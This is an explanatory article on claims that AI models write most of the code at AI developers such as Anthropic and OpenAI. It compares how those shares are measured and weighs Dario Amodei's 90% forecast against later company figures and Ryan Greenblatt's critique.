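# Claims that AI models write nearly all the code at the companies that build them

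## How code is written and merged at an AI developer

Since 2025, several AI developers have reported that their own models now write most of their code, but these similar-sounding claims cover different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. A few months earlier, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote 100% of his own code and that he no longer made even small edits by hand, according to Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

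The 80% and 100% figures can both be true. The 80% is a share of lines across a whole company, counted by software, while the 100% is Cherny's account of about two months of his own work on a product built to write code. A company could employ many engineers like him and still measure 80%, because some colleagues type some lines themselves and ordinary programs, rather than AI models, generate some of the files.

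### The path of one change

A company keeps its source files, together called its codebase, in one or more repositories, where version-control software preserves every past state. Suppose an export button isn't working, which Anthropic gives as an example of a newcomer's task. An engineer types the request to a coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which is an AI model that can read and edit files and run commands. The agent looks for the button in the code, changes some lines, runs the tests, reads any errors and repeats these steps until the task is done. Engineers call each of these actions a tool call. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Claude Code made about 21 tool calls in a row at the company before a person stepped in, up from about 10 six months earlier.

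A count of AI-written code could include every line the model generates, but the total would be large and not very informative, since an agent may write the same function three times before a version passes the tests.

Code can next be counted at the commit, a saved and labelled set of changes in the repository's history. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, a reader quotes a rule of this type for judging claims about AI-written code: "measured by what gets committed to relevant repositories". The rule excludes discarded attempts but doesn't specify which repositories are relevant. That choice may substantially affect the result at a company that keeps product code and experiments in separate repositories.

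To propose a change to colleagues, the engineer or the agent opens a pull request, a set of changes to a shared codebase that a person, a model or both review before it is merged. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a single command that hands this stage to the agent. Claude commits the pending changes, writes the message that describes them, opens the pull request in the user's name, reviews the code and fixes the faults it judges to be real. It then monitors the pull request for up to seven days and deals with failed checks, conflicts with other people's changes and reviewers' comments. The name on a pull request is therefore poor evidence of who wrote its code. The code can also change after the pull request is opened, so a count taken then may differ from one taken at merging.

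On the team that builds Claude Code, the repaired button would then face a series of checks, which Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, sets out:

1. Before the pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags careless or suspicious code), and a second agent reads the changes in a fresh context, without the first agent's working history.
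2. Once it is open, an automatic battery of checks called continuous integration runs the tests across several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents hunt for bugs in parallel while others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate pass looks for security faults.
4. A classifier rates the risk of the change and sets the number of people who must approve it: none, one or two. Some parts of the codebase always require a person.
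5. The change enters a merge queue, where the checks run again on the newest version of the code.

In its teaching material, Anthropic describes an older routine in which a pull request waited until a reviewer had read all of it. By March 2026, a team of reviewing agents was running on nearly every pull request at the company, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026).

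Once the repair clears the queue, it is merged code, meaning code accepted into a codebase that others use or that gets deployed. Anthropic measured its 80% figure at this point, but the public does not have the working button yet. According to Wang, the team puts a typical change behind a flag, a switch that keeps it off for outsiders while employees try it. The team then releases it gradually, first to users on the latest version and then to those on the stable one. If something breaks, the team turns the flag off or reverts the change. Counting only lines still in the product a month later would give a stricter measure, because a count at the merge includes lines that the team soon removes.

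The AI share of code depends on the unit of measurement as much as on the point at which it is measured. In December 2025 Cherny said that his output over the last thirty days was 259 pull requests, 497 commits, 40,000 lines added and 38,000 lines removed, all of it Claude's work. Willison (2025), a weblog post by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the statement and dates it to 27 December. Cherny's output for the month was 40,000 lines measured by additions, but only about 2,000 measured by the growth of the codebase. His AI share is 100% in every unit, but where people and models both contribute, the share differs by unit. If people corrected two lines by hand in each of a hundred pull requests, and an agent added 10,000 lines in one more, the AI share would be about 1% of the pull requests and 98% of the added lines.

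Claude Code has its own repository, but Anthropic also runs a monorepo, one very large repository that many projects share. The company merged an average of around 2,500 changes a day there in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September, according to Anthropic (2026) in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the accompanying chart as showing about 17,000 a day earlier in September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The company thus seems to compare an average for May with something close to a record day, though growth was steep on either reading. Willison also reports that by mid-July "antique change requests", from a new in-house review system named Antique, had almost entirely replaced pull requests in the monorepo, so a count of pull requests would have fallen nearly to zero while the company merged more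 code than ever.

### What kinds of code there are

An export button is part of a product, but products account for only some of the code at an AI developer. Much of the rest never reaches customers, and some is never merged into a shared codebase.

| Kind of code | What it does | Where it usually ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Runs the chat applications on the web, desktop and phone | Merged and deployed |
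| Developer tools | Lets programmers use the models, as Claude Code does | Merged and released |
| Serving systems | Runs finished models on many chips and answers users' requests | Merged and deployed |
| Training infrastructure | Feeds data to a model in training and coordinates the machines | Merged, then run inside the company |
| Evaluations | Tests what a model can do and how it behaves | Merged if the tests recur, otherwise dropped |
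| Research experiments | Tries out an idea about training or about a model's behaviour | Often dropped after a few runs |
| One-off scripts | Draws a chart, converts a file, searches a log | Dropped |
| Machine-generated files | Records exact library versions, or translates a specification into code | Often merged, though nobody typed them |

One-off code means scripts, commands and experiments that someone runs once or a few times and never merges. Including it in a percentage can change the result considerably. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, one engineer said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude", while the engineer kept conceptually difficult problems and design problems. If that habit was common, counting one-off code would have raised the AI share. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental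 code, while the measured figure of more than 80% covers only merged lines.

Machine-generated files, by contrast, lower Claude's measured share, because Anthropic counts them in the total but does not credit them to Claude. If Claude is credited with 80% of the lines, the other 20% therefore includes lines that people didn't type.

Teams also use agents for different things. In August 2025, building new features made up 54.6% of Claude Code use on Anthropic's pre-training team, which helps to train the models, and much of that consisted of running extra experiments. The security team spent 48.9% of its use on understanding existing code, which may produce no new lines, so a percentage of lines written by AI misses most of this work. The teams working on alignment and on the later stages of training used Claude Code for visual interfaces more than other teams did, often to display their data.

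Several rows of the table describe work that contributes to what the field calls AI R&D, which is all the work of making a new model, including choosing and designing experiments, building, running, analysing and deciding. Anthropic divides the making of a leading model into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and the supervision of training, and research, which covers choosing experiments and interpreting results. Both involve code, but an engineer can do a fair amount of AI R&D without writing any, for instance by deciding that an experiment isn't worth running. And when an AI repairs an export button, the repair adds to the share of code written by AI but isn't AI R&D in any useful sense.

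### From autocomplete to agents

For most of the history of programming, it was easy to tell who wrote a line of code, and the version-control system recorded it. The first widely used AI coding tools changed this only a little. They worked as autocomplete, proposing the rest of a line or the next few lines, and the programmer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. Chatbots came next. According to Anthropic, people there used chatbots between 2023 and 2025 to generate short snippets, which they copied into their text editors. Although a model had written the snippet, the repository recorded the person who pasted it.

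Coding agents removed the need to paste code by hand. Before Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Use of coding agents has since spread well beyond AI developers. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic notes that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main public host for software, has more than doubled since late 2025.

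Because the agent makes the edit itself, a company can log which lines came from it, which makes it feasible to measure AI's share of the code. The shift to agents has also made authorship less useful to know. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, argues in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* that "Who made this change?" no longer suffices when Claude has assisted with every pull request. She advises asking for what one needs, whether that is the cause of a fault, an expert on that part of the code or the reason for a decision. Fung also had not seen a commit without Claude's assistance in four months. This is a weaker claim than saying that Claude wrote the code, since a commit can count as assisted even when a person typed most of it.

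It can also be hard to identify the person behind a request. Cherny told an audience in June 2026 that another Claude does the prompting in most Claude Code sessions, and that on many mornings Claude has pull requests ready that it came up with by itself (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'*). O'Reilly, the technical publisher, describes an Anthropic employee named Cat who went to solve a problem from a feedback channel and found that a colleague's change had already fixed it. The colleague hadn't been working on the problem, but had earlier scheduled Claude to look through the channel for anything that had gone 24 hours without a reply and open a pull request for it. Claude wrote the fix, and the colleague, who had presumably never seen the complaint, came closest to being its human author because he wrote the standing instruction.

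### Why AI developers are a special case

Other software companies report lower figures. Nolan, for example, cites about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025. These figures have changed quickly, so different dates probably explain part of the gap, but AI developers also work under different conditions from their customers.

Anthropic builds the tool it is measuring. Everyone on the Claude Code team must use Claude Code, which Fung lists among the team's few non-negotiable rules, and employees try new features before the public does. When the agent handles a task badly, the people affected can fix it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) says that the company has also "thoroughly molded its workflows around AI", and reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees.

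Price is another difference between AI developers and their customers. Cherny said he was managing a few hundred agents on the morning of his talk, and that on some other days he manages thousands or tens of thousands. A customer running that many agents would pay list price for all of them, and Lichtenberg mentions business buyers shocked by their bills. A developer that runs its own model still needs computing power, which is scarce and expensive, but it doesn't pay another company's margin on the model.

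Employees may also have a model before anyone else does. Anthropic's productivity charts mark when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from when the model was released. Willison cautions that the public release dates he added to the chart of merges are not when Anthropic's engineers could start using each model. An outsider who compares a developer's percentage with the abilities of the model then on sale may therefore be looking at the wrong model. In its 2025 study, Anthropic called its position privileged, partly because of early access, and warned that its findings likely did not apply to other organisations.

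These companies also sell coding agents, and a high percentage helps advertise them. How the companies calculate that percentage therefore deserves scrutiny, though their incentive is no reason to assume the figure is false.

AI developers differ most from other companies that use coding agents in what they do with the code. A bank gets more banking software, while an AI developer uses some of the additional code to train and test its next model, which may then be a better programmer. If this process went far enough, it would become recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people doing the work. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point.

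## What Anthropic has said about its own code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Since then, he and his colleagues have given percentages for Anthropic itself, nearly all between 70% and 100%. The figures don't rise steadily over time, because some speakers described one engineer or product and others the whole company, and they often didn't say whether they meant merged code or everything the models wrote.

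| Date | Speaker | Statement | Whose code | Which code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, perhaps "essentially all of the code" in twelve | Not specified | Not specified |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Anthropic | "Code written" |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% is "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Anthropic and some companies it works with, then many teams | Not specified |
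| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | 100% | His own | Everything, down to small edits |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" | The rest of Anthropic | Not specified |
| January 2026 | A spokesperson | 70% to 90% | Anthropic | Not specified |
| 2026 | Krishna Rao, finance chief | "90%-plus" | Anthropic | Probably includes scripts and experiments |
| June 2026 | The Anthropic Institute | More than 80% in May | Anthropic | Lines merged to production |
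| June 2026 | Cherny | "100%" | Claude Code | Not specified |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, in its Risk Report | A "large majority" | Anthropic | Code merged into production codebases |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, in its share prospectus | More than 90% in September | Anthropic | Contributions to the company's code |

### The forecast and Amodei's defence of it

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research collected Amodei's remarks and compared them with what he could learn about the company. Amodei thought that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, between June and September 2025. He was less sure about twelve months ahead, saying only that "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. Greenblatt, who is otherwise critical, points out that people often misreport this as a firm prediction.

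Amodei also said that programmers would still specify the conditions, the overall app and the main design decisions. His forecast was about who would write the code, so a software company could have AI write 90% of its code without losing any programmers.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, but he was talking about programming in general, so the most natural reading is that he meant the whole industry. The forecast was bold even for Anthropic alone. He spoke only a month after Claude Code came out, so if he meant merged code, he expected AI's share at his own company to rise from a few percent to 90% within six months.

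Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew judged the forecast in a September 2025 column for The Information, a technology news site, headlined *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. They took Amodei to mean all code everywhere and asked Claude to grade him, and it gave him an F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys isn't strong evidence, but these estimates would have to be very wrong for the forecast to be right. The columnists also spoke to Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the startup Julius AI, who said he wouldn't be surprised if AI was writing or drafting 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users interact with. He put the share significantly lower for backend code, which runs the infrastructure behind it.

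In the same month Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He added that people had thought his forecast false because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. This didn't answer Palazzolo and Drew, who had counted code, not engineers. His range is also wide, since the share of code not written by Claude is three times as large at 70% as at 90%. Greenblatt suspects that Amodei had only a vague sense of the number.

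Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes Amodei arguing that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", who can edit the code, write the hardest 10% or supervise a group of models. His argument explains why a high AI share needn't cause layoffs, but it isn't evidence that the share had reached 90%.

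In October Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, interviewed Amodei. Amodei brought up the forecast himself and called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies Anthropic works with. Benioff asked whether the model now wrote 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei answered "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several articles then reported that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Greenblatt doesn't blame the journalists, since Amodei made the strong claim first and never clearly withdrew it.

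### Greenblatt's inquiry

Greenblatt had more to go on than Amodei's three remarks. An Anthropic employee had claimed at The Curve, an AI conference, that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, and Greenblatt had also talked privately with people who worked there. He arrived at three estimates for October 2025:

- On a minority of teams, AI wrote around 90% of the merged lines.
- Across the whole company it wrote much less than that, "more like 50%".
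- Counting all code that was of any use, including scripts that someone ran only once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

The first two estimates are compatible. If the teams at 90% produced a quarter of the merged lines and the other teams averaged 37%, the company would be at 50%. Amodei's "on many teams" could therefore have been roughly right while his "absolutely true" was wrong. Greenblatt calls the employee's claim at the conference "straightforwardly false".

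Outsiders can't check the private conversations, and Greenblatt presents the numbers as his current understanding rather than a count. But Anthropic's later measurement supports him. If Claude's share of merged lines had already been 90% in October 2025, it would have had to fall to just over 80% by May 2026, even though the models improved considerably in those seven months. A straight line from about 3% in February 2025 to the May 2026 figure passes through roughly 45% in October. Adoption needn't follow a straight line, but his guess of 50% is at least close to that estimate.

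To judge the forecast, Greenblatt also had to decide what counts as code. He included the sort of work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by commits to the relevant repositories. He excluded code that a model produces during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. He also excluded synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates, and probably one-off code that nobody merges. A model in training may write enormous amounts of code, so counting it could push the AI share close to 100% even if no engineer had changed how they work.

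In another respect, his test favors Amodei because it counts code that people would never have bothered to write themselves, as long as it is the kind of code they might have written. If researchers who once made do with two or three web pages for viewing their results now ask Claude for dozens, every line of those pages adds to the AI share.

Greenblatt charitably assumed that the forecast was about Anthropic. He read "three to six months" as a median guess of about four and a half months, with roughly a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of the company's code within six. By October he thought nine to fifteen months was more likely, which would mean between December 2025 and June 2026. He estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit" if he had given a full forecast in March.

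A forecaster gains one bit over another by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the other gave it. On Greenblatt's reading, Amodei had allowed a 35% chance of missing the six-month mark. Greenblatt was thus supposing that he would have put that chance at a little over 70%. Even a forecaster certain of the miss would have gained only about 1.5 bits over Amodei, so on this charitable reading Amodei's error was real but not outlandish.

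Greenblatt objected more to the lack of a retraction than to the missed date. Anthropic has an incentive to make AI progress look fast, and its plans for limiting catastrophic risks from AI depend partly on the public trusting what it says about its models. He advised giving little weight to Amodei's off-the-cuff statements and asked the company for an official figure, with a precise account of what the figure covered. He suggested that it could appear, for example, in a system card, the report on abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model. He admitted that this was a somewhat strange place for it and that another regular report, if Anthropic produced one, might be better. He praised Amodei for making predictions at all, and asked for more of them about the next three to twelve months, with clear criteria and more meaningful measures, such as which engineering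 tasks AI could do on its own.

Readers disagreed about the estimates. One programmer with over twenty years' experience, who had repeatedly got poor results from AI assistants, thought even 50% was far too high. Another found 50% plausible and guessed that AI's share of their own code had reached that level a few months before.

A more substantial disagreement was over how much more productive engineers would be if AI wrote 90% of the code. Greenblatt had guessed less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. A reader of the Redwood Research blog objected that engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of their pull requests. If Greenblatt was right, the reader argued, the quality of committed code must have fallen a lot. The reader would have been surprised if productivity rose less than fourfold.

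The objection seems to conflate low value with low quality. An engineer can commit a clean, well-tested page for browsing experiment results that nobody would have spent a day building by hand. The page passes review and raises the AI share of code, but it adds much less to the company's useful output than its line count suggests.

### Figures from 2026

In January 2026, two people at Anthropic gave different figures for the share of the company's code that AI wrote. Cherny, who had stopped writing code by hand, said it was "pretty much 100%" across the rest of the company as well, while a spokesperson said 70% to 90%. The spokesperson's range is closer to what Anthropic measured four months later. Cherny was perhaps generalising from his colleagues on Claude Code, who use the tool more than almost anyone, though Nolan, who reported both figures, says that even Claude Code's own code was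 only about 90% written by the tool.

Other leaders also gave high figures. In February Mike Krieger, the Instagram co-founder who had joined Anthropic to run its products, said "effectively 100%". Rao gave his "90%-plus" on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*. TechSpot took this as a sign that Anthropic was ahead of other technology companies, including Google at 75% and Microsoft at 20% to 30%, but noted that such numbers aren't always comparable.

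Anthropic published its measured figure of more than 80% in early June, in *When AI builds itself* by the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research group. The leaders' higher estimates also counted one-off code, which the measured figure excludes. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, partly because its records miss some of the lines Claude wrote.

One-off code explains the gap well for Rao's figure but rather badly for Cherny's "pretty much 100%". Suppose Claude wrote 80% of the merged lines and every line of one-off code. For Claude's total share to reach 90%, one-off code would have to make up half of all lines, which is believable at a company that runs so many experiments. For the total to reach 99%, one-off code would have to make up 95% of all lines.

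Journalists soon mixed up the two numbers. The Decoder put "over 90%" in the headline of its article on the Institute's work, although the article gave the measured share as more than 80%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* has the right number, but "its own code" can also mislead. Claude consists mainly of a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and neither people nor models write those line by line. The 80% is Claude's share of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents merge, including code for ordinary products.

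At a conference in June, Cherny described the product as "Claude Code, 100% written by Claude Code", and by then he had gone about eight months without writing a line of code by hand, Lichtenberg reports. Cherny also said that month that one internal tool was producing 65% of the product team's new code. That figure is lower than the others only because it covers one tool, and AI as a whole may have written much more of the team's code.

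In August Anthropic published a Risk Report, one of its regular assessments of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic stated in the report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The phrase could mean 70% or 95%, so it adds little to the number from May. However, the statement specifies merged production code, unlike most of the earlier ones by individual leaders.

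The most recent figure comes from the prospectus (S-1) for Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered the first version in late October, under a headline that put Claude's share at 90%. In an amended version released on 2 November, Anthropic stated that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has more to lose from an error there than from a loose remark on a podcast. The prospectus figure is closer to the official number that Greenblatt had asked for a year earlier.

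"Contributions" could mean lines of code or whole changes, and the share can differ considerably depending on which is counted. Lines seem more likely, because Anthropic also reported how much code each engineer contributed. That amount was about eight times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times that level in the third.

These volumes also show that the AI share can rise without people writing less. If 20% of the lines in the second quarter and 10% in the third came from somewhere other than Claude, this remaining code would have grown, per engineer, from 1.6 times the whole 2024 volume to 4.5 times. The actual remainders are somewhat smaller and include files that ordinary programs generate, so the calculation can't establish how much people still type. But the share could pass 90% just because Claude's output grew faster than everything else.

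### Whether the forecast came true

If Amodei meant all code everywhere, he was wrong by a wide margin. The estimates in The Information's column were less than half of what he had predicted, and the share for production code was even lower. Four months after his deadline, a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that programmers in the United States put on GitHub, as Nolan notes. Python is one language and GitHub hosts only some of the world's code, but nothing in the other figures suggests that AI wrote close to 90% of the rest.

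The forecast is closer to correct for Anthropic's merged code, but still wrong. AI's share of that code was probably around 50% in October 2025, just after the forecast's six months ended, and more than 80% in May 2026. If the figure in the prospectus measures the same thing, the share had passed 90% by September 2026, a year after the latest date Amodei had given.

The May figure could understate how close Anthropic then was to 90%. If ordinary programs generated a tenth of the merged lines, a Claude share of 81% of all lines would be 90% of the lines that either people or Claude wrote. Greenblatt's range of nine to fifteen months might then have been narrowly right. If all merged lines are counted, the 90% mark probably came slightly later than he expected too.

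Amodei's prediction is most likely to have been right if code includes every useful script and experiment. Greenblatt thought AI's share of this broader count was already nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025, and Anthropic's leaders estimated it at 90% or more by the following spring. But these are estimates, and a company has little reason to log commands that someone runs only once. On this reading, the prediction may have come true by September 2025 or a few months later. Greenblatt doubts that most listeners would have understood Amodei this way.

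Some teams at Anthropic probably did reach 90% in time. That would be enough to vindicate Amodei's narrower October claim, "on many teams", but his March forecast didn't mention particular teams. If one team at one AI developer were enough to fulfill it, the forecast would have been much safer than it sounded. His claim about the companies Anthropic works with is harder to assess because he didn't name them to Benioff.

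The second half of the forecast was for March 2026. Some individuals had certainly reached "essentially all" by then, including Cherny. The company as a whole apparently had not, since Claude's measured share of merged lines was only somewhere above 80% two months later. Anthropic's June paper also said that people "will stop writing code entirely" once the quality of AI's code matches theirs, so the company evidently regarded this as still to come. However, Amodei had said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by March, so the miss counts against him much less than if he had said it would be.

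Amodei made another forecast, with a similar hedge, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That window closes in January 2027. The share of merged lines written by AI won't show whether he was right, because engineers also decide what to build and check whether it works.

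## What OpenAI and other AI developers have said about theirs

In January 2026, the month Cherny said he no longer edited code by hand, someone asked an OpenAI researcher known on X as "roon" how much of his coding AI models did. He answered, "100%, I don't write code anymore," according to Nolan. In another post, he wrote that programming had "always sucked" and that he was glad it was over.

Roon's answer covers one person, and a researcher probably writes many experiments that nobody merges. Anthropic has published a measured company-wide share of merged lines written by AI, but OpenAI apparently never has. OpenAI staff have instead estimated the percentage of AI-written code for one app, described a product with no hand-written code, and released detailed statistics on how much they use Codex.

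### Remarks about the whole company

At OpenAI's DevDay conference on 6 October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users", according to a copy of a live blog of the event. The company's announcement that day, *Codex is now generally available* (2025), instead reported that nearly all of OpenAI's engineers used Codex, up from just over half in July, and that they were merging 70% more pull requests each week.

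If nearly all engineers use Codex, then Codex users almost certainly write nearly all the code, even if the tool produces little of it. If an engineer types 1,000 lines in a week and has Codex write one 20-line test, all 1,020 lines are the work of a Codex user, but Codex wrote only about 2% of them. Altman's statement about Codex "users" is therefore a far weaker claim than saying that Codex itself writes nearly all the code.

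Later data suggest that the difference mattered at the time. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) compares how many the company's staff used in Codex and in ChatGPT. Through August 2025, the average worker used less than 10% of their tokens in Codex. The average engineer had moved mostly to Codex by December. So when Altman spoke in October, many of the engineers he counted as Codex users may still have been getting more text from ChatGPT. They presumably pasted some of it into their files as code, so AI's share of the code could have been higher than Codex's.

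The most quoted figure for OpenAI comes from its president, Greg Brockman, who spoke in April 2026 at AI Ascent, an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Asked how startup founders should build when the models keep improving, Brockman told them to lean in. He said that over December, agentic coding tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code", according to a transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026).

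He seems to have meant programmers in general, since he was giving founders advice and didn't mention OpenAI's own repositories in that answer. But The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026), which cites Business Insider, presents the 80% as a figure for OpenAI. It also raises the question of whether the figure means 80% of committed lines or 80% of coding work in which AI played some part. Brockman probably wasn't giving a company statistic, which is where that question would matter. The same article notes that in another podcast interview, in early April, he had described the December change as a jump from about 20% to about 80% of typical engineering tasks. He used the same two numbers for tasks and for code, so they are more likely rough estimates than measurements of either.

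Brockman spoke more directly about OpenAI's own code in late April on the podcast *The Knowledge Project*. The episode page quotes him as saying of the share AI now writes that "it's hard to know what percent is not". He could have meant that the remainder is too small to notice, or that people and models now work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The Next Web interprets the remark in roughly the second way. Under either interpretation, he came closer to saying that AI writes almost all of OpenAI's code than he did with his 80% figure, but he was also admitting that he had no number.

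### The Sora app for Android

OpenAI's engineers have been more specific about single products. Hum and Marsan (2025), in *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days*, estimate that Codex wrote 85% of the Android version of Sora, an app for generating videos. Four engineers built it between 8 October and 5 November 2025, and employees had an internal version after 18 days. (OpenAI no longer offers Sora.)

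Hum and Marsan don't explain how they arrived at 85%, but they describe what the engineers did themselves. The engineers designed the app's architecture, implemented the login system and basic networking, and wrote a few representative features from start to finish as examples for Codex. When they asked Codex for a settings screen with almost no context, the results were unreliable. The results were much better when they told it to use the same architecture and patterns as an existing screen. The human-written code therefore shaped much of what Codex wrote, so it mattered more than its 15% share suggests.

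The engineers also tried leaving everything to Codex. They prompted it to "Build the Sora Android app based on the iOS code. Go" but soon abandoned the attempt. The resulting app technically worked, but it was unpleasant to use and its code was unreliable. One reason was that Codex couldn't see the app running, so it couldn't detect that scrolling felt wrong or that a screen was confusing.

In other respects the project suited Codex unusually well. Sora already existed for the iPhone, and an app's logic, such as its data models and validation rules, is much the same on iPhone and Android. Codex could read the iPhone code and write an equivalent in another programming language. Much of the 85% was probably such translation, and the share might have been lower for an app that nobody had built before.

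### A product with no hand-written code

Another OpenAI team decided in advance that AI would write all of its code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, says the team began with an empty repository in late August 2025 and didn't allow its members to write any code by hand. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team, which had three engineers at first and later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product and a group of outsiders was testing it, but Lopopolo doesn't say what it does.

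The million lines include the product and its tests, documentation, internal tools and the scripts that manage the repository. Codex wrote all of these except for some existing templates that people supplied for the initial structure. It also wrote the first version of the file of instructions for agents working in the repository.

The engineers found the start slower than they expected. When Codex failed at a task, they couldn't fix the code themselves, so they asked what the agent was missing and had Codex build that too. Much of their work went into this surrounding equipment, which engineers call a harness:

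- **Instructions.** The team first put all its guidance in one long file. This left less room for the task itself, and the guidance soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs the agent to more detailed documents.
- **Access to the running app.** Codex can start a separate copy of the app for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs. It could thus check its own repairs, which the Sora team had needed people to do.
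- **Automatic rules.** Programs written by Codex check that each part of the code depends only on the parts it is allowed to use. Their error messages contain instructions for fixing the fault, which the agent then reads.
- **Cleanup.** Codex tends to copy patterns already in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers at first spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", and later set up recurring Codex tasks to find and correct it.

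By February 2026, Codex could reproduce a reported bug, fix it, record a video of the repaired feature, respond to comments and merge the change, all from a single prompt. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing. Brockman said at the Sequoia event that OpenAI still makes sure a human is responsible for all merged code, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026). If that applied to this team too, a person there could be responsible for code they hadn't read.

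Lopopolo's account is good evidence that a small team can build and maintain a working product without typing any code. It is weaker evidence of how much code engineers would leave to Codex if they had the choice. The Sora team had that choice the same autumn and estimated that it left 85% of the code to Codex. Lopopolo's team also had an empty repository that it could arrange entirely for agents, while most engineers at a large company have to work with older code. Lopopolo cautions against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment, and the team doesn't yet know how coherent such a codebase will remain over several years.

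### "Instrumental in creating itself"

In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Some headlines shortened this to "Codex built itself". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement.

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), gives examples of the model's work but not the share of code it wrote. The research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns in it, and build applications for comparing the new model's behavior with that of earlier models. Engineers used it to trace faults users were encountering. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

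In another example, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per user request. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to detect progress, clarifying questions and happy or unhappy replies, ran them over all the session logs, and wrote a report. This is useful research assistance, but the code was probably one-off.

OpenAI says that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped its staff improve the training and deployment of later ones, so in the claim that the model helped create "itself", the word refers to a series of versions. People directed the work throughout. Ars Technica observed that some other software companies were already using such tools for similar jobs, including managing deployments and handling test results. The claim would be equally true whether AI had written 30% or 95% of the code behind the model.

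### How much OpenAI's staff use Codex

In June 2026 OpenAI published much more precise figures, but they measure use of its products. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed Codex and ChatGPT records for people with personal accounts, people with organizational accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. They used automated classifiers to sort requests by type so that no researcher had to read the messages.

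*OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share of OpenAI's employees using Codex rose from roughly 40% in August 2025 to nearly 98%. Constantin stresses that OpenAI, which sells Codex, supplied every number.

| Group | Users active on Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Accounts through an organization | 17.3% | 63.3% |
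| OpenAI workers | Nearly 98% | 99.8% |

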